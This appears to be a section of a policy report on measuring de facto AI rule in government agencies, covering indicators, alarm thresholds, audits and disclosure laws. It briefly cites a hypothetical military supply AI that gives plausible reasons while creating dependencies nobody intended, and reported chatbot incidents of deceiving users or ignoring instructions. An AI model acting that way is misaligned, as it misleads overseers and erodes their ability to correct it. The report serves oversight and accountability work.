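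No measurement can decide the cases in between. Two officials may know the same facts and disagree about whether fraud matters more than hardship, and a year of AI briefings may have changed one official's mind. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by whether people's judgements are true to their own values, and they accept that transcripts usually don't reveal those values. People have always taken their values partly from parents, teachers and newspapers, so there is no version of that official free of outside influence to compare her with.

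The comparison also needs a group that hasn't used the AI, and such groups are getting harder to find. Officials who avoid it still talk to colleagues who use it and read reports that it drafted. Once everyone forms their views with the same few systems, the lottery can only compare more exposure with slightly less, and researchers will find a small effect even if the real one is large. Answers collected while some officials and voters still make up their minds without AI would give later researchers a baseline they couldn't collect themselves.

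## Combining the indicators, setting alarm levels and keeping the measurement independent

An override rate that is ambiguous on its own is much easier to interpret alongside the other six indicators. The table gives all seven for four invented agencies.

| Reading | Tax office | Benefits office | Planning ministry | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 90% | 90% | 5% | 85% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 30% | 4% |
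| Planted errors caught | 80% | 10% | 75% | 60% |
| Choices that a second search for options would change | 3% | 4% | 35% | 5% |
| Substitution time | 2 months | 14 months | 1 month | 3 years |
| Retained capacity | 60% | 6% | 95% | 40% |
| Steering response one year after a minister's order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The tax office and the benefits office have the same AI share and override rate. But if every draft that officials overturned was wrong, the tax office's AI makes errors in 2.5% of drafts (the 2% override rate divided by the 80% of errors that officials catch), and 0.5% of drafts are still wrong when they go out. On the same assumption, the benefits office's AI is wrong in 20% of drafts, and 18% go out wrong. Tax staff could also do most of the work themselves, and their decisions change when the minister wants them to, so the tax office has delegated a great deal without losing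 control.

The benefits office shows the strongest evidence that AI governs in practice. AI drafts nearly every decision, officials rarely notice its mistakes, and they couldn't take the work back quickly. An inspector should still compare the office's steering response of 0.3 with that of similar offices without AI.

In the planning ministry, AI drafts almost nothing but draws up the shortlists, and officials would change 35% of their choices if they saw what it left out (fourth row). If that figure was 6% when staff drew up the lists, AI now determines many of the ministry's choices, even though the ministry looks safest on the first three rows. Staff could take over the shortlists again within a month, so this is easy to undo.

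The assessment of the licensing authority also needs to measure how decisions change when the supplier alters the system. Suppose the company changed a scoring rule last spring for its own commercial reasons, and decisions shifted by 95% of the intended amount within a week. Then the company can steer the system but the minister cannot, and replacing it would take the minister three years. This pattern supports a finding of rule by the supplier, and the remedy is a different contract.

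*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, also treats control and reversibility separately. It rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score describes a single moment, while permanent disempowerment also requires that people never have a realistic means of restoring their influence. The planning ministry would score fairly low on human agency but would be far from meeting the condition for permanent disempowerment.

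### One index or separate readings

Averaging readings into a single score can hide a failure, though a government with 500 agencies would be tempted to do it because it would have 3,500 readings. The next two agencies illustrate the problem. Each has five readings, scored from 0 to 100, where 100 means that people are firmly in control.

| Reading | Customs agency | Pensions agency |
|---|---|---|
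| Errors caught | 70 | 95 |
| Control over options | 70 | 90 |
| Ease of replacing the system | 70 | 95 |
| Retained capacity | 70 | 2 |
| Steering response | 70 | 90 |
| **Average** | 70 | 74 |
| **Geometric mean** | 70 | 43 |
| **Lowest reading** | 70 | 2 |

The pensions agency has the better average, although almost nobody there could do the work without AI. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, ranks the two agencies more sensibly. But it drops to zero if any score is zero, so one badly run exercise could give an agency a combined score of zero however well it did on the other four.

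Averages can also hide a trend. If an agency trains its approvers and the score for errors caught rises from 50 to 80, while retirements cut the score for retained capacity from 50 to 20, the average of the two stays at 50.

Averaging also hides whether both parts of de facto AI rule are present. Suppose a government scores three agencies from 0 to 100 on how far AI determines their decisions and on how hard that is to reverse. The first agency scores 90 and 10, the second 10 and 90, and the third 50 on both. All three average 50, but only the third has much of both problems. Taking the lower of the two scores gives 10, 10 and 50, which is closer to the definition. Someone still has to judge how many points a substitution time of 14 months is worth, because the data don't determine it.

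It therefore makes more sense to publish the separate readings and combine them with a rule, such as inspecting any agency that fails at least one reading on who settles decisions and at least one on reversibility. A single score is still useful for getting attention, as long as readers can see what went into it.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

The best-developed proposal for a composite index in this area measures something different. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose tracking how much power four groups have over one another: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They build on Dahl's work and describe each relationship by several dimensions:

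- The bases are the resources one group can use, such as data or money.
- The means are how it uses them, for instance by passing a law or funding research.
- The scope is which parts of the other group's behaviour it can affect.
- The degree is how far it changes the chance of each response.
- The costs are what it takes for one side to exert influence and for the other to comply.

Four groups have 12 one-way relationships. With six numbers for each (the costs count twice, once for each side), the index would have 72 numbers, and more if the "technology sector" were divided into companies. Kim and colleagues call it futile to look for a single figure for an actor's total power over everyone else, and they warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. They would publish a profile for each group, a set of numbers for each relationship, and a written report.

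Proponents want an index because such measures have changed policy before. The Human Development Index drew attention away from national income alone, and American competition authorities use the concentration index described earlier to assess market dominance. The proponents don't aim for equal power, because they think governments should have more say than companies over regulation.

The index would not detect rule by AI, because its definition of power covers only relations "among human actors". Kim and colleagues say they want to measure the groups that shape algorithms, not the algorithms' own power. Even if AI made every decision in the benefits office, those decisions would still count as the government's. The index could be more useful for the licensing authority, where a company has gained power over a ministry.

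It also has no values yet. Kim and colleagues have developed the concept, the first of ten steps recommended in a handbook from the OECD and the European Commission. They suggest choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. The experts would include people from technology companies, who would help decide how to measure their own industry's power. Anonymity reduces the pressure on the other experts to agree with them, but they would still have an interest in the outcome.

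### Where to set the alarm

The simplest kind of alarm is a fixed minimum, which an agency can derive from what would go wrong below that level. The office described earlier, where 1,500 of 10,000 weekly cases are urgent, needs a retained capacity of at least 15% to protect the people in those cases, so it might set the alarm at 20% to allow for measurement error. A minimum can detect an agency that has been in a bad state for years, but the alarm doesn't go off while capacity falls from 80% to 21%.

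An alarm based on the trend would go off at that fall but never at an office stuck at 6%, so a government also needs an alarm based on the level. Trends are also noisy. If approvers catch about half of 200 planted errors each year, chance alone can make two years' results differ by about 10 percentage points, so a fall from 52% to 45% may mean nothing. Three falls in a row are more convincing but take three years to observe.

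Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, which would serve as a third kind of alarm. They say the level should depend on what each field needs for legitimacy and reversibility, and suggest that the US standards body NIST could treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk. But "minimum presence" can mean two things. On a committee of five that needs four votes, AI can hold up to three seats if every decisive coalition must include at least one person. With three AI seats, the two people can together block any measure but can't pass one without AI votes. If people must be able to pass a measure without AI votes, AI can hold at most one seat.

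A participation threshold also doesn't measure whether the people present are paying attention. A person signs every decision at the benefits office, so the office would meet any such threshold even though it misses 90% of planted errors.

### False alarms when the condition is rare

An agency is "hollowed out" here if AI settles most of its decisions and its staff can no longer take them back. Suppose 5 of a country's 500 agencies are hollowed out, and a combined test flags 90% of hollowed-out agencies (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of sound ones (its specificity).

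| | Hollowed out | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 24.75 | 29.25 |
| Cleared | 0.5 | 470.25 | 470.75 |
| Total | 5 | 495 | 500 |

The test flags about 29 agencies, of which only 4 or 5 are hollowed out. Although the test seems accurate, about 85% of its alarms are false because only 1 in 100 agencies is hollowed out.

A second test with the same accuracy, run only on the flagged agencies, would leave about four real cases and one false alarm. These numbers hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same case logs, and the logs are wrong, the second test will mostly repeat the first one's errors. An AI-off exercise is therefore a better second test than another analysis of the logs.

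The number of flags is a poor national indicator while the condition is rare. The test would flag 25 agencies even if none were hollowed out, so a minister who saw 29 flags couldn't tell whether there was a problem. If 50 agencies were hollowed out, the test would flag about 68, and two-thirds of those flags would be correct. Flags therefore become more credible as the condition spreads, but by then the warning is less useful.

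If three inspectors spend two weeks at each flagged agency, 29 visits take about 175 weeks of work, which four full-time inspectors could do in a year. A national government could easily afford this, but suspending AI at all 29 agencies, 25 of which are sound, would be expensive.

### Whether the alarm would come in time

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that lets AI manage its military supplies. The system reroutes stock for efficiency, gives plausible reasons when anyone asks, and over six months creates dependencies that nobody intended. Officers discover them only in combat, when they are too extensive to undo quickly. An annual inspection could miss the whole process.

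To set an alarm early enough, an agency has to know how low it can fall and still recover, how fast it is falling, and how long it takes to respond. If $L$ is the lowest recoverable level, $v$ the fall per year and $d$ the delay in years, then

$$\text{alarm level} = L + v\,d.$$

Suppose an office can rebuild as long as its retained capacity is at least 10%, because that leaves enough experienced people to teach others. Capacity starts at 60% and falls by 8 points a year. The office measures it annually, takes six months to confirm a bad result, and needs another 18 months to find money and recruits. Capacity could fall by 24 points during this delay of up to three years, so the alarm should be set at 34%.

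With the alarm at 34%, the first reading below it comes in year four, at 28%. New staff arrive two years later, when capacity is 12%, just enough for the office to recover. With the alarm at 25%, the first reading below it comes a year later, at 20%, and capacity is down to 4% by the time new staff arrive. If capacity fell twice as fast, the alarm would have to be at 58%, and the office would trigger it almost as soon as it started using AI.

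Nobody knows the right value of $L$ for a government office. The model by Park and colleagues contains such a threshold, but they calibrated it to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats Kulveit and colleagues' call for research to find these tipping points, and warns that the decline may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. It suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might eventually give a warning in time. Moon and Boudreaux suggest measuring the remaining distance to their end state, in which a single coalition decides everything. An office could become impossible to restore long before then, so this distance would make the situation look safer than it is.

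The delay is easier to shorten. The office could cut it from three years to perhaps one and a half if it tested a small group every three months and a budget rule released money for recruits as soon as a second test confirmed the first. The alarm could then be set at 22%, and there would be fewer false alarms.

### Who holds the data

The people with the best records for these measures often have reasons to distort them.

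| Reading | Who usually has the records | How the figure could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI share | The agency | Managers count AI drafts as staff work, or the reverse |
| Override rate and review time | The supplier of the case software | A software update changes which edits count as material |
| Options left out | The AI supplier | The supplier deletes the log to save storage |
| Underlying models | Suppliers and subcontractors | They treat the model's name as a trade secret |
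| Retained capacity | The agency | Managers choose their best people for the exercise |

Whether the distortion raises or lowers a score depends on what follows from a bad result. Managers will want a high score for retained capacity if a low one leads to public criticism, but they may be happy with a low one if it brings money for extra staff.

An override quota can quickly make the override rate useless as a measure of human review. Suppose a ministry worries about rubber-stamping and requires officials to change at least 5% of drafts. An official who handles 400 a day then needs 20 changes. The easiest change is to move a start date by one day, which counts as material because it affects when the claimant gets paid. Override rates rise across the country even though officials read no more of the drafts than before.

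Auditors can sometimes tell from the figures that officials are changing drafts to meet a quota. Suppose the quota is 5%, and 20 officials each handle 2,000 drafts a week and change 5.2% of them on average. In any given week, about a third of the officials would fall below 5% by chance. If all 20 finish just above 5%, they are almost certainly adjusting how many drafts they change to meet the quota.

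An override rate can also be zero because overrides aren't allowed. Australia's aged-care system has used a mandatory Integrated Assessment Tool since November 2025. Human assessors collect the information and the software sets the level of support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that assessors couldn't override it, even when someone whose health had got worse was classed as needing less help. The department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. The requests show disagreement that the override rate couldn't, but without the total number of assessments we can't tell what share were disputed.

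Australian agencies have a poor record of self-reporting. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they did, and ten didn't mention it. All 23 would still have passed an audit that checked only for compliance, because they had met the general duty to publish information about their work, as Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* points out.

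One regulator said that it didn't use AI without human oversight, while outside evidence showed that a program calculated fees in its online portal. Both could be true if the fee calculator isn't AI. The OAIC recommends that agencies disclose every kind of automated decision, from simple calculators to machine learning, which would remove this ambiguity.

### When AI compiles the statistics about AI

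A government may also let AI do the counting. Anthropic's index of its own research has this weakness, because Anthropic's models did the rating. In an agency, the same system might draft the letters, sort edits into material and trivial, and write the quarterly report on human control. If it tends to classify its own drafts as staff work, every later figure will contain the same error.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that monitors need AI anyway, because there are too many records for people to read. In their design, AI screens the records and people judge what it flags. They distinguish this from handing over judgement, but the distinction is weaker than it sounds, because people who see only the flagged records depend on the software's selection, as a minister depends on a shortlist.

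Monitors can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the records that the software did not flag. If they read 300 and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged records contain one. But 1% of a million records is 10,000 cases. A sample of 3,000, if also problem-free, would lower the limit to 1,000 cases but take ten times as long to read.

### What independent checks would cost

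Each entry in the raw logs should record the draft, the model version, when the official opened the file, and the official's first and final responses. The software should write the entry at the time, because anyone reconstructing it later could make it look better than it was. An agency could send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The auditor could then detect tampering without holding any claimants' medical records. Storage is cheap, and the greater drawback is the loss of privacy for staff, because the logs would record every pause. A union would reasonably want a rule that managers can't use the logs to discipline individuals.

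Outside auditors need a legal right to see both the agency's and its suppliers' records, and a budget that neither the agency nor the suppliers control. Bollinger and colleagues consider lasting funding from outside the industry the most valuable single step. They would also treat AI companies' safety disclosures as statements by an interested party. People who understand both the software and the agency's work are scarce. If the auditors rely on a model from the agency's supplier, they may miss problems that the model fails to detect.

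Some evidence can be collected without anyone's permission. Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching public procurement databases for spending that shifts to fewer suppliers, contract changes that widen what a system may do, and budgets that depart from stated policy. These records often go back decades, which provides a baseline from before AI. They can show that a system's role has grown, but not whether officials still check its work. The suggestions come from a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and nobody has tested them on a confirmed case.

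Visits to randomly chosen agencies would find problems that the alarm misses, and managers couldn't avoid a visit by improving only the figures that trigger the alarm. If inspectors visited 50 of the 500 agencies at random each year, they would reach at least one of the five hollowed-out agencies in about four years out of ten. The visits would require roughly seven more full-time inspectors.

An inspection also disrupts the agency. If ten of the 50 staff in the earlier example work without AI for two weeks, the office falls about 1,600 cases behind, even with the others working at full capacity. It then needs a little under two weeks to catch up. The rarity of public scandals doesn't justify skipping inspections, since failures can stay hidden for years.

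### Monitoring in late 2026

In June 2026, Boudreaux described to RAND a plan for "agency audits", where "agency" means people's capacity to act. The audits would assess each new AI model for its effect on human decision-making, as evaluators already do for cyberattacks and biological risks. They were still in development at the time, and no finished version seems to have appeared since. Such an audit could find that a model tends to narrow the options it presents. It couldn't show how the model's effect differs between the tax office and the benefits office, which might both use it, so governments would have to audit workplaces too.

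Most large-scale measurement covers individuals. Sharma and colleagues say they would like to measure all forms of disempowerment, but chose one that affects individual users because it was tractable. Bollinger and colleagues describe the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The observatory examined more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of behaviour such as deceiving users or ignoring instructions. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, though wider use of AI agents could explain some of the rise. The observatory shows that outsiders can run continuous monitoring, but its transcripts contain little evidence of who makes public decisions.

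*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, aims to collect indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. Such a dashboard depends on figures that others publish, and hardly anyone publishes figures for the seven indicators here.

Official monitoring consists mostly of disclosure duties. In Quebec, according to Blakes (2026), organisations that make a decision about a person exclusively by automated means must tell that person and, if asked, explain the main reasons. A regulator could count these notices to get a partial AI share, but the count would leave out every decision that an official signed.

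From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially informs. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) explains that the rule covers federal agencies, systems run by outside suppliers, and AI chat tools that managers allow staff to use for such decisions. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes that organisations can withhold commercially confidential details only if disclosure could harm commercial interests, not if it would merely attract criticism. The government has also asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

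IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026) cites OAIC research in which 86% of Australians said government should report publicly on the technology it uses to inform decisions. But the new duty covers only kinds of decisions. It doesn't require agencies to publish how many decisions there are, how often staff overturn them or whether anyone could do the work by hand. The tax office and the benefits office could both comply by publishing the same sentence in their privacy policies.
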